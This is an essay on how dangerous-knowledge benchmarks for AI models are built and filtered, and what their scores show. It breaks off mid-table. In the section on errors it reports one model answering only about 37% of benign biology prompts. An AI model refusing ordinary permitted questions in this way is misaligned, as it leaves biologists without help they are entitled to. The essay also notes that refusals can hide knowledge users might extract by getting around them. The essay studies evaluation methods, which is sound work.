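# Do Filtered Question Sets Measure Expert-Level Dangerous Knowledge in AI Models?

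## What these tests are and what their scores are meant to show

Tests of hazardous knowledge are sets of questions that AI developers, government institutes and independent laboratories use to measure how much AI models know about subjects that someone could use to cause mass harm, chiefly virology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists write the questions, most of which are multiple choice. For some of the best-known sets, the test-makers keep only the questions that people outside the field fail to answer. Developers compare a model's score with that of human specialists, and the comparison becomes part of the case for or against extra safeguards. People commonly conclude from a high score that the model has expert-level knowledge of something dangerous. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on several assumptions, some of which are hard to check.

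An *item* is one question together with its answer options and its answer key. The *answer key* is the answer that the test-makers score as correct, even if it is wrong. An invented item about music could be "Which note do listeners hear when a B-flat clarinet plays a written D?", with the options A, C, D and E. The key is C, because a B-flat clarinet sounds a whole tone lower than its written notes. Most people who have never played such an instrument will have to guess. A *non-expert filter* drops an item when too many people without training in the field answer it correctly, so if most of a group of non-musicians chose C, the clarinet item would be dropped. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, both went through filters of this kind. The *expert baseline* is the score that specialists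 reach on the finished test, though SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped to build VCT, notes that its specialists often answer only a subset assigned to them.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test score, so it can be high for one interpretation and low for another. A good mark on fifty items like the clarinet one is decent evidence that somebody understands musical notation, but poor evidence that they can play the clarinet.

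### Why the questions are proxies

The most direct test of whether a model could help make a weapon would be to let it try, which nobody can responsibly do. Even a written exam on the dangerous steps would be hazardous, because the questions and answer key would be useful to an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *The WMDP Benchmark* for asking about related knowledge instead. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. They divide knowledge into three bands, from safe textbook science through specialist methods to weapon recipes, and take their questions from the middle band. Each question covers something a person would learn before the hazardous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of it. At least two experts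 from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material before release.

Another way to build a proxy is to replace the dangerous organism with a safer one. For the biology questions in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta used biological agents with properties similar to those of the dangerous ones but less potential for harm. Tasks can use the same substitution. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation for OpenAI in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign stand-in organisms in a simulated laboratory.

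Speed is another advantage, because a computer can put a few hundred multiple-choice questions to a model and mark the answers without human help, whereas a trial with human participants takes far longer to arrange. SecureBio received access to one OpenAI model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026); OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Question sets are also easy to combine. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai explains that the organisation wants each test to measure one specific capability, so that it can assemble a suite for a given route of attack and reassemble it when the threat changes.

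WMDP is a proxy for the real hazard, and the connection between the two is a hypothesis. Li and colleagues claim more for a low score than for a high one. A model that does badly probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but one that does well may still be unable to put what it knows together in the right order.

### How a score enters a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) illustrates what happens to such a score. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential and to use them. A model crosses CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the scarce specialists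 whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

VCT is one of three kinds of automated test that Anthropic ran for CB-1. Anthropic counts a VCT score as "notable" if it reaches the human expert average of 0.221. Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.47 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 0.56 for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger overall in biology. On two longer virology tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, both above the threshold of 0.80. On the remaining test, on screening DNA orders, it scored below the lowest level of concern.

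The marking helps explain why experts average only 22%. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the format of the text-only part of VCT. Each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. Somebody who tossed a coin for each statement would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements. An expert who scores 22% may therefore know a good deal, and a model's 59% does not measure how much of virology it knows.

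Anthropic concluded little directly from the VCT score of 0.59. It wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones it had already treated that way. It therefore applied classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, controls on who may have an exemption, and security against theft of the model. The VCT result is consistent with that decision, but any score above 0.221 would probably have led to the same one. Anthropic ran no trial with human participants for this model because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond what Mythos 5 could already do.

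Other developers draw different conclusions from similar results. At OpenAI, a "High" rating for biological risk means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats, as Fortune (2025) reported when ChatGPT Agent became the first product to receive it. Reflection's Beam beat the expert reference by 15 to 31 percentage points on all four biology knowledge tests the company ran, but Reflection rated its biological risk "Limited". The company was asking whether Beam adds anything to what comparable open-weight models already offer, and several of those score as high or higher. Anthropic instead compares a model with a description of harm. A reader therefore cannot tell from an above-expert score alone which risk rating should follow.

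### The inference in four steps

Between a filtered item and a worry about weapons there is an argument, which test reports seldom write out in full:

1. People without training in the field fail the item.
2. So the item requires expertise.
3. So a model that answers it has that expertise.
4. So the model could give a person expert-level help.

To support the opening claim, a test-maker needs a record of answers from enough untrained people, and needs to report the conditions under which they tried: how long they had, whether they could search the web, and whether they had any reason to make an effort. Most non-musicians will fail the clarinet item if they only glance at it, but most will find the answer if they have ten minutes and a search engine.

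Showing that an item requires expertise also takes evidence about experts, because people without training fail broken items as well as hard ones. Specialists should be able to reach the answer marked correct independently, by using their knowledge. Suppose whoever wrote the clarinet item had transposed in the wrong direction and marked E as correct. Few non-musicians would choose E, so the item would survive the filter. A filter based only on non-experts' answers could not distinguish this item from one that only experts can answer.

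The move from people to models is, I think it fair to say of most test reports, the least argued.

People tend to learn related facts together. Someone who knows that a written D sounds as C on some instruments has almost certainly read scores and knows much else about music. A model may answer correctly only because that one sentence was in its training data or because the wording of the options contained a clue. Showing that it has the wider knowledge requires testing it on new questions, reworded questions, questions without options, and material that cannot have been in its training data. Anthropic used unpublished biological sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics in its CB-2 tests to provide such unseen material.

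Only an experiment with people can settle whether a model could help a person. The usual design is an *uplift study*, which compares people working with and without a model. In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues wrote of models with rising biology scores that "it remains unclear whether they uplift novice users", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A model's advice can fail to help in the laboratory. In transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study, models frequently gave novices incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises.

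### Three meanings of "expert-level"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from shifts in the meaning of "expert-level." In the narrowest sense, a model is expert-level when its test score matches that of specialists. Cai uses this sense when he reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, matched the median virologist on VCT questions in the virologist's own narrow area. Even in this sense, the special
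ists' score can be defined differently. Meta's baseline for a molecular biology test is the median score of biologists who answered questions matched to their expertise, while Anthropic's baseline for VCT is an average.

"Expert-level" could also mean that a model knows what specialists know. That is a claim about a whole field, and a test only samples the field, so much depends on how the questions were chosen. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes VCT as covering knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is difficult to find through web searches. A high score is stronger evidence that a model has this knowledge if the questions cover it evenly than if they cluster in areas where good questions were easy to write.

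The most demanding sense is being able to do what specialists do: plan work over days, notice when something has gone wrong, and decide what to drop. CB-2 is a threshold of this kind. The Opus 5 card reports that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then had each model run a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign by itself. The goal was 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 failed to deliver the full set in either of its two runs, and in one it gave up on the selectivity goal partway and produced 17 unranked designs. Three runs are thin evidence, but Anthropic gave them weight in judging that Opus 5 is the weaker model, despite its similar test scores, and does not cross CB-2.

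### Errors in both directions

A test score can overstate what a model knows. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on a test of rare biological expertise was corrected from 61.6% to 59.2% after it emerged that the model had had web search and the models it was compared with had not. If a score were inflated enough to push a model over a threshold, biologists with ordinary questions would face unnecessary restrictions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of a set of benign biology prompts, a share that rose to 57% in early November. These figures show how often a cautious model can refuse harmless questions, though they don't establish that an inflated test score caused the refusals.

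Scores that understate a model's knowledge are more dangerous than scores that overstate it, and they arise easily. Reflection found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the marking software treat clear answers as missing. The company corrected for this. Refusals have a larger effect. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no additional training, but differs in what it will answer. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. Anyone who took the lower score as a measure of knowledge would have underestimated what a user could extract by getting around the refusals. Some people have the training to use such help. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways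 that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Developers respond by erring toward higher scores. Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot of the model reached, including a version without safeguards. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for "High". This is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous model, but it also makes the score closer to an upper limit, since a model gets credit for refusing questions it may not have been able to answer.

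## How questions are written and filtered

Four widely used tests differ in how their questions were chosen. GPQA and VCT put their questions to human non-experts, WMDP describes no such step, and the fourth test used AI models instead of people.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") to contain biology, physics and chemistry questions that a clever person with a search engine could not answer. A specialist wrote each question, with four options. Another specialist in the same domain, called an *expert validator*, then tried to answer it, to check that someone other than the writer could reach the correct answer. After one revision in response, a new expert validator answered the revised question.

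The procedure had no second revision, so a fault could remain even after someone had spotted it. The last validator of one physics question noted that it applied a technical term to the wrong kind of object and suggested a correction, but the question was released with the faulty wording.

Three non-experts, highly skilled people working outside their own field, also attempted each question. They could search the web, stood to earn large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they still answered only 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

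Rein's team paid almost $100 an hour on average. A rough budget for one question allows 30 minutes for the writer, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts, for a total of two hours, or about $200. The whole dataset cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of the researcher who ran the project. In practice, the three non-experts together spent over an hour and three quarters on a typical question, while the specialists in its subject spent about an hour. More money would have bought longer checks, but recruitment was also hard because most people with deep expertise already have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

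The standard set has 448 questions. GPQA Diamond, the part that developers usually report, has 198 of them. A question belongs to Diamond if it meets two conditions:

- Both expert validators chose the key, or one chose it and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
- Most of the non-experts answered incorrectly, which with three people means at least two.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* summarizes the rule without the exception for a validator's mistake, but the exception affects many questions. Across all the questions the team collected, expert validators agreed with the writer 65% of the time. The team read the remaining answers by hand and found that in about a quarter of them the validator had explained their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%.

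Suppose a validator answers E to the clarinet item from the previous section, then writes, "I transposed in the wrong direction, C is right." The item can stay in Diamond if the other validator chose C. If the first validator instead explains why E is correct, the item is dropped, no matter how many non-musicians got it wrong. This seems a sensible way to keep good questions that an expert answered carelessly. But somebody has to judge which admissions are convincing, and an unsure validator may defer too readily to a confident question writer.

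GPQA's Diamond subset holds the questions with a wide gap in performance between the specialists and the outsiders who happened to try them. Calling it the hardest part of GPQA, as people often do, is slightly misleading, because the selection rule excludes questions that both expert validators got wrong, and those would be either even harder or broken.

### VCT

VCT is meant to test troubleshooting, which exams usually miss. Troubleshooting makes up much of laboratory work, and researchers learn it from colleagues more than from textbooks. Each question therefore describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* credits the test mainly to researchers at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that also helped lead WMDP.

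For SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience; the average was nearly six years. It recruited some by email and many at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where it could explain the project to dozens of people in person. The questions cover virology methods that could serve both beneficial and harmful research, along with closely related methods. The team left out general molecular and cell biology and a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous.

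Other experts then reviewed and edited each question double-blind, so neither side knew who the other was. Finally, the team removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Sixty-eight experts had contributed more than 500 questions. After filtering, 322 remained, of which 221 included an image and 101 were text only.

More than a third of the submissions were removed, but SecureBio doesn't say how many were rejected at review and how many were dropped because non-experts answered them, so it is difficult to judge how strict the non-expert filter was. If reviewers rejected 170 questions for being unclear, the non-expert filter removed very few, whereas if reviewers rejected only 20, it accounted for most of the removals.

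The expert check also differs from GPQA's, in which validators had to choose an answer and the team recorded whether it matched the key, whereas VCT reviewers examined and improved a question, possibly without answering it first. Agreeing with a reasonable answer is easier than finding it alone. Virologists' average score of 22.1% on VCT questions chosen to suit their own specialities suggests that the difference is large here. SecureBio interprets the keys as the consensus of a few virologists, which individual virologists often fail to reproduce.

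A second version of VCT came out on 24 July 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it has 279 questions, of which 107 are text-only and 172 need images. That is 49 fewer image questions than the original and six more text-only ones, so at least six text-only questions are either new or rewritten from image questions. A search found no published account of the changes. SecureBio had noticed earlier that models' answers to a few questions consistently differed from the answer key, so corrections to the keys might explain some of the removals, but this is a guess.

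The test version matters when comparing a model with the human reference. Anthropic's threshold of 22.1% for Claude Opus 5 is the expert average on the original test. Reflection used 21.1%, the expert score on the text-only part of the new version. These references are close, but a model could score differently on the two versions just because the questions differ.

### Two tests without human non-experts

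To write the WMDP questions, Li and colleagues began with threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take. Their specialists then wrote questions about knowledge that someone might need along the way. The resulting set has 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. Experts checked the questions for quality, but Li and colleagues do not report how often these experts independently reached the keyed answers. They also describe no stage at which non-experts tried the questions.

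WMDP used a filter to remove hazardous questions. The team immediately removed any question that a specialist flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two further specialists checked every question for sensitive content. The team removed 122 biology questions in this way. Unlike a non-expert filter, which removes easy questions, this filter removed the more dangerous ones, which may also have tested some of the more specialised knowledge.

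Some WMDP questions would probably have failed a non-expert filter. Li and colleagues write that certain biology topics consist mainly of knowledge a low-skilled person could readily get from routine online sources. They also acknowledge that many biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training. They recommend that future tests use questions that are difficult to search for, citing GPQA as an example. A high WMDP score can show that a model knows a lot about a worrying subject, but the way the test was built gives no reason to think that only experts have that knowledge.

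Early results fit this. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology part of WMDP but 39% on GPQA Diamond when that test was released. The comparison is loose because the tests differ in subject and in how the model was questioned, but both have four options and the gap is large. Filtering is also expensive. WMDP cost at least $48 per published question, while GPQA cost roughly $270 per question in the standard set and $600 per question in Diamond.

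*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) replaced the non-experts with AI models. The test has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Its rules prohibit content related to weapons of mass destruction, so it does not test hazardous knowledge, but it clearly shows the effect of this kind of filter. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize fund, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

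Contributors first put each question to several leading models. It went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times, and the organisers and selected reviewers approved the final set.

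When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by adding more options. This is a reasonable way to discourage lucky guesses, but it also means that a contributor could adjust a question until the models of the day got it wrong. Those failures are much better evidence about the models than about people. The rules also welcomed trivia and local customs alongside graduate-level problems, so some questions might require no expertise beyond having grown up in a particular place.

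Filtering by model also complicates comparisons between models. A model used to filter the questions starts at a disadvantage because most of the questions it could answer have been removed. A later model with the same overall ability but different gaps in its knowledge would score higher. Phan and colleagues say that low scores result partly from the design.

### The choices that define a filter

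The table lists the three filters that depend on a person or model failing to answer a question. "Not stated" means SecureBio's announcement of VCT gives no details.

| | GPQA Diamond | VCT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to fail | Most of three skilled people from outside the field | Non-experts, number and background not stated | Several leading AI models |
| Time | Over 35 minutes on average | Not stated | Does not apply |
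| Help | Web access | Web search | Does not apply |
| Incentive | Large bonuses for correct answers | Not stated | Does not apply |
| Threshold | At least two of three wrong | Not stated | Wrong answer, or worse than guessing if multiple-choice |

The background of the non-experts probably matters most. If a physicist with a doctorate fails a chemistry question after half an hour, that is better evidence that the question requires chemistry than if someone who left science at sixteen fails it. GPQA's use of skilled outsiders therefore makes its filter demanding. If Rein's team had used people with no scientific education, the filter would have kept many questions that any science graduate could work out. For a test of hazardous knowledge, the right group depends on whom the developer is worried about. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with some technical training. Reflection ran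 a small trial of whether its model helped novices to plan, and recruited people with at most an undergraduate education, all outside science. A question could separate experts from Reflection's novices but not from the people Anthropic's threshold covers.

A non-expert's failure to answer a question is stronger evidence of its difficulty when they had enough time and incentive to try. GPQA's non-experts had good reason to try, and they spent longer than budgeted. But half an hour is short compared with the weeks or months a determined person could spend on a problem. "Google-proof" means that a capable outsider did not find the answer in one sitting, which is a much weaker claim than that an outsider could not learn it.

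A threshold determines whether to keep a question when the non-experts disagree. GPQA keeps a question even if one of the three non-experts gets it right, so that a lucky guess doesn't remove a good question. Requiring all three to fail would produce a smaller set with fewer easy questions, but each decision would still rest on only three people's answers.

The last choice is whether non-experts may consult an AI model. Unrestricted web access could include chatbots, so test-makers need to say whether it does. This made a limited difference when GPQA appeared, because GPT-4 got only 39% of Diamond right. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a ready-made version of the test, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 92.9% by December 2025. A non-expert who copied that model's answers would now get nearly every question right.

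Whether forbidding AI help during filtering is a defect depends on the filter's purpose. It is the right choice for measuring what a model adds to a search engine, because otherwise the filter would remove the questions on which a model is useful. But the results describe only people without AI, so people using AI today may not need expertise to answer questions that passed a filter in 2023.

### Answer formats and chance levels

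GPQA and WMDP questions have four options, one of which is correct, so a test-taker who knows nothing would get about a quarter of them right by guessing at random. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, that is about 50 correct answers.

Guessing makes scores in the twenties and thirties look better than they are. If a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. For GPQA's non-experts, who scored 34%, *k* is 0.12. On this model, half an hour of searching gave them the answer to about one question in eight. The figure is approximate because the model ignores partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two of the options.

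The same floor applies when a model loses knowledge. Li and colleagues score WMDP by checking which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so every question gets an answer. When they tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small model, its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing alone would produce about 25%, so the score could hardly have fallen much further.

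Knowing that exactly one option is correct can help a test-taker who lacks the knowledge being tested. Inspect Evals prints a sample question that gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be enough to tell them apart clearly. A physicist would work out the minimum difference from the lifetimes. Somebody who knows no quantum mechanics could reason that if any difference is big enough, every bigger one is too, so the single correct option must be the biggest, which is the right answer. This shortcut would not be enough if the question asked for every sufficient difference, because the test-taker would need to know which options were above the minimum.

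About 76% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam require a short exact answer, which is usually very difficult to guess. The rest are multiple-choice questions with five or more options, so a guesser would score at most about 4.8% on the whole test. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1%. Models can score below the guessing level because the filter kept multiple-choice questions on which models did worse than chance. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading small rises near zero as progress.

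VCT's select-all format makes a lucky guess much less likely to succeed. A question with *n* statements has 2ⁿ possible sets of true-or-false marks, and only one earns credit, so a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

A harmless question in this format could ask which of these statements about a B-flat clarinet are true: (1) a written D sounds as C; (2) its part is written a whole tone higher than it sounds; (3) it sounds an octave lower than written; (4) a clarinettist and an oboist reading from the same page will produce the same pitches. The first two are true. Someone who understands how the clarinet transposes but wrongly thinks the oboe transposes in the same way will also mark the last statement as true and score zero, the same as someone who knows nothing about clarinets.

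This penalizes partial knowledge, and the penalty grows with the number of statements. A person who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of four-statement questions right but only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of ten-statement ones.

The format also widens the gaps between test-takers' scores, so a model that scores more than twice as high as the experts may be only moderately more reliable on each statement. If every question had four statements, the virologists' average of 22.1% would correspond to judging 69% of statements correctly, and Claude Opus 5's 59% would correspond to 88%. With ten statements, the figures would be 86% and 95%. These are rough illustrations, because errors on the same experiment probably cluster.

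The format also affects the non-expert filter. When one option out of four is correct, a non-expert who knows nothing will sometimes guess right, which counts against a good question. Select-all questions have the opposite problem, because a non-expert who understands most of the material will usually still fail. Someone who judges 90% of statements correctly would fail nearly two thirds of ten-statement questions, so those questions would seem to require an expert. SecureBio says that people can answer VCT questions in either open-ended or multiple-choice form, but doesn't say which form its non-experts used. Readers therefore can't tell whether the non-experts failed because they didn't know what had gone wrong in the experiment or because they misjudged one statement out of ten.

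## What a handful of answers can show about a question

A question passes GPQA Diamond's non-expert filter if at most one of three people gets it right. The test-maker wants to know the question's *true success rate*, the share of all such non-experts who would answer it correctly under the same conditions. The test-maker can only estimate that rate, and three answers are a very small sample.

### Three answers

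Suppose the three people answer independently and each has probability *p* of being right. All three fail with probability (1 − *p*)³, and exactly one succeeds with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The question survives in either case, so its chance of survival is the sum of the two.

If non-experts can only guess among four options, *p* is 0.25 and the question survives the filter with probability 0.84. That probability falls to 0.50 if half of non-experts can answer the question, and to 0.22 if 70% can. The filter therefore discards about one in six questions that non-experts can only guess at. It also keeps more than one in five questions that 70% of them can answer, although the set is meant to contain only questions they can't.

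If three out of three people fail a question, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, because at that rate three people in a row would fail 5% of the time. If one of the three answers correctly, the rate could be as high as 86%. Three failures are also stronger evidence that a question is hard. They are about 16 times as likely at a true rate of 25% as at 70%, while exactly one success in three is only about twice as likely. Readers therefore learn more from the number of correct answers to each question than from only a list of the questions that passed the filter.

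These figures assume that the three people make mistakes independently. If they all search the web and trust the same first result, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and their three answers will give little more information than one. In the extreme case, where they are always right or wrong together, a question with a true rate of 70% survives 30% of the time instead of 22%.

The filter is still useful because it removes most of the easy questions. Over a few hundred questions, the test-maker can estimate the average difficulty fairly well even if the difficulty of each question remains uncertain, but only by using answers that were not used to choose the questions.

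### Why a new group finds the questions easier

Imagine a pool of 300 questions, with 100 at each of three true success rates for non-experts: 25%, 50% and 70%. On average, about 84, 50 and 22 of them survive filtering, or 156 in all. The non-experts whose answers were used for filtering got these 156 questions right only 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Three new people of the same ability would be right 39% of the time.

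Both groups answered the same questions. Each question passed the filter partly because it was hard and partly because the people who tried it happened to do badly, and a new group does not share that bad luck. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It occurs whenever someone selects cases for an extreme result and then measures them again. It would occur even if everyone guessed on every question in the pool. The filtering group would then score 17% on the questions that passed, and a new group would score 25%.

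Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept questions that AI models had failed, shows the same thing. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the test's contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, note that models still score above zero on the finished set. They attribute this to noise, since a model can guess right on one run and wrong on another. The organisers chose to leave such questions in. Running the filter again would have lowered the scores, but partly by again selecting questions on which the models were unlucky.

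The remedy is to select questions without using the answers that will be measured. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how answers change when a customer moves from one commercial model to another, used its screening answers only to choose benchmarks and collected new ones for the analysis. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests AI models as judges of other answers, had a "hard" subset of 245 items that at least one of the seven judges under test had gotten wrong. The researchers acknowledged that this biased the subset toward those judges' particular weaknesses, and built another 139 hard items without using the judges' errors.

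### Which experts scored what on GPQA

The filter raises the experts' score. A question enters GPQA Diamond only if at least one of its two expert validators chose the correct answer, so the validators could not have scored below 50% on Diamond, regardless of their expertise. If the rule had required both to be right, they would have scored 100% even by guessing. Because the filter also lowers the non-experts' score, the gap between the two groups looks wider than it would if new experts and non-experts answered the same questions.

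People quote at least four expert scores for GPQA, often without the sample each one comes from.

| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | The original validators | Every question the team collected, before filtering |
| 74% | The same validators, with mistakes they explained themselves counted as agreement | The same questions |
| About 81% | The original validators | Diamond, which their answers helped to select |
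| Just under 70% | Experts recruited later by OpenAI | Diamond |

The 81% appears as 81.3% for Diamond in labindex, a catalogue of benchmarks, and as 81.2% in R&D World's account of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which uses it as the human baseline. Diamond's entry rule excludes questions that both validators got wrong, so if the figure covers both validators' answers, one validator must have answered incorrectly on roughly 74 of the 198 questions. Those questions got in because the team accepted that the wrong answer was the validator's mistake.

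The last figure is the only one in the table from people who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company had recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond and that its o1 model had outscored them. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, quoting the journal *Nature*, gives the experts' score. It is about 11 points below the validators' 81%, and regression to the mean predicts a fall. But the whole fall can't be attributed to that effect, because OpenAI's experts may have been less closely matched to the questions or may have tried less hard.

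In September 2024, whether o1 outscored experts on this test depended on which baseline in the table one used. It averaged 77.3% on a single attempt, which is above the baselines of 65%, 70% and 74% but below the one of 81%. OpenAI used the most suitable baseline, because a new group of experts is the fair comparison, although its announcement gives neither the number of experts nor their time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the test-makers recruited them, because small samples give noisy baselines and recruitment can bias them. The dispute about o1 no longer matters in practice, since Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, above every human figure, but it could easily recur on a newer test where models and specialists have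 similar scores.

People copying the figures also move them from one sample to another. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* attributes the 65% to the standard set of 448 questions, while *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) attributes both 65% and 74% to Diamond. *FrontierScience*, a later OpenAI paper, credits a 70% baseline to Rein's team, though the number appears to come from OpenAI's own experts. Artificial Analysis gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as results on Diamond, but the 34% cannot be the filtering group's score on that set. At most one of three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, which limits the group's score to 33.3%.

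### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

A non-expert filter lets broken questions through and raises their share of the questions that remain. An item is *miskeyed* if its answer key is wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 items written are miskeyed, and that 90% of these survive the filter but only 50% of the sound items do. The 90% figure would result if each non-expert picked the option wrongly marked as correct about 20% of the time. This is slightly less often than by guessing, because a few non-experts find the true answer, which the key marks as wrong.

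The filter keeps nine miskeyed items and 45 of the 90 sound ones, so the miskeyed share is now 9 out of 54, or about 17%. The filter has added no errors, but it has removed a larger proportion of the sound items than of the miskeyed ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes this relationship as θ = π*c*/*f*, where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, *c* is the fraction of wrongly labelled cases that survive, *f* is the fraction of all cases that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels afterwards. In the example, 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.54 gives the same 17%. Guo tested the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 50,000 images that people had relabelled and a large number of image classifiers as filters. Of all the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. The share rose to 28% among the images that one particular classifier got wrong, and to 61%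 among those that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of the images in this last set were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is the kind of image somebody looking for hard pictures would want.

Sixty-six classifiers are a far stricter filter than three people, so the 61% doesn't predict the rate for GPQA or VCT. Guo also found cases where the effect did not appear. In ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier had misclassified, one annotator's blind check found about 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. People had picked out clear single-object images for that set after the filter. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set, 10.5% against 19.2%. Guo suggests this may be because its builders removed questions that annotators judged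 invalid. A competent human check after the filter seems able to undo the effect.

GPQA's expert validators provide such a check. Suppose that two experts answer each of the 54 surviving items and that an item stays only if both choose the key. If each expert picks a wrong key one time in four, the rate expected by chance, both pick it one time in 16, and on average 0.56 of the nine miskeyed items remain. Suppose also that both experts choose a sound key half the time, which requires each to be right about 71% of the time. Then on average 22.5 of the 45 sound items remain, and the miskeyed share falls to about 2.4%.

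Diamond's exception for admitted mistakes raises the miskeyed share a little. Suppose that when exactly one of the two experts matches the key, the other convincingly explains an error a quarter of the time if the key is sound, and mistakenly concedes a tenth of the time if it is wrong. The test-maker then keeps about 27 sound items instead of 22.5, and the miskeyed share is 3.2%. New experts who worked through Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked 7 of its 198 questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the 10% and the other inputs are invented, but the match suggests that the calculation isn't wildly off.

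### When experts share a mistake

The drop to 2.4% depends on the experts making their errors independently, and often they won't. If the writer of the clarinet item transposed in the wrong direction and marked E as correct, another clarinettist in a hurry may well make the same mistake. Specialists read the same textbooks and attend the same conferences, so a misconception one of them holds is likely to be common in the field.

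The table compares separate mistakes with the opposite extreme, in which either all the experts match a wrong key, which happens one time in four, or none do. It uses the same 9 miskeyed and 45 sound items. On sound items, each expert is right 71% of the time, independently of the others.

| Experts who must choose the key | Sound items kept | Miskeyed share, separate mistakes | Miskeyed share, shared mistakes |
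|---|---|---|---|
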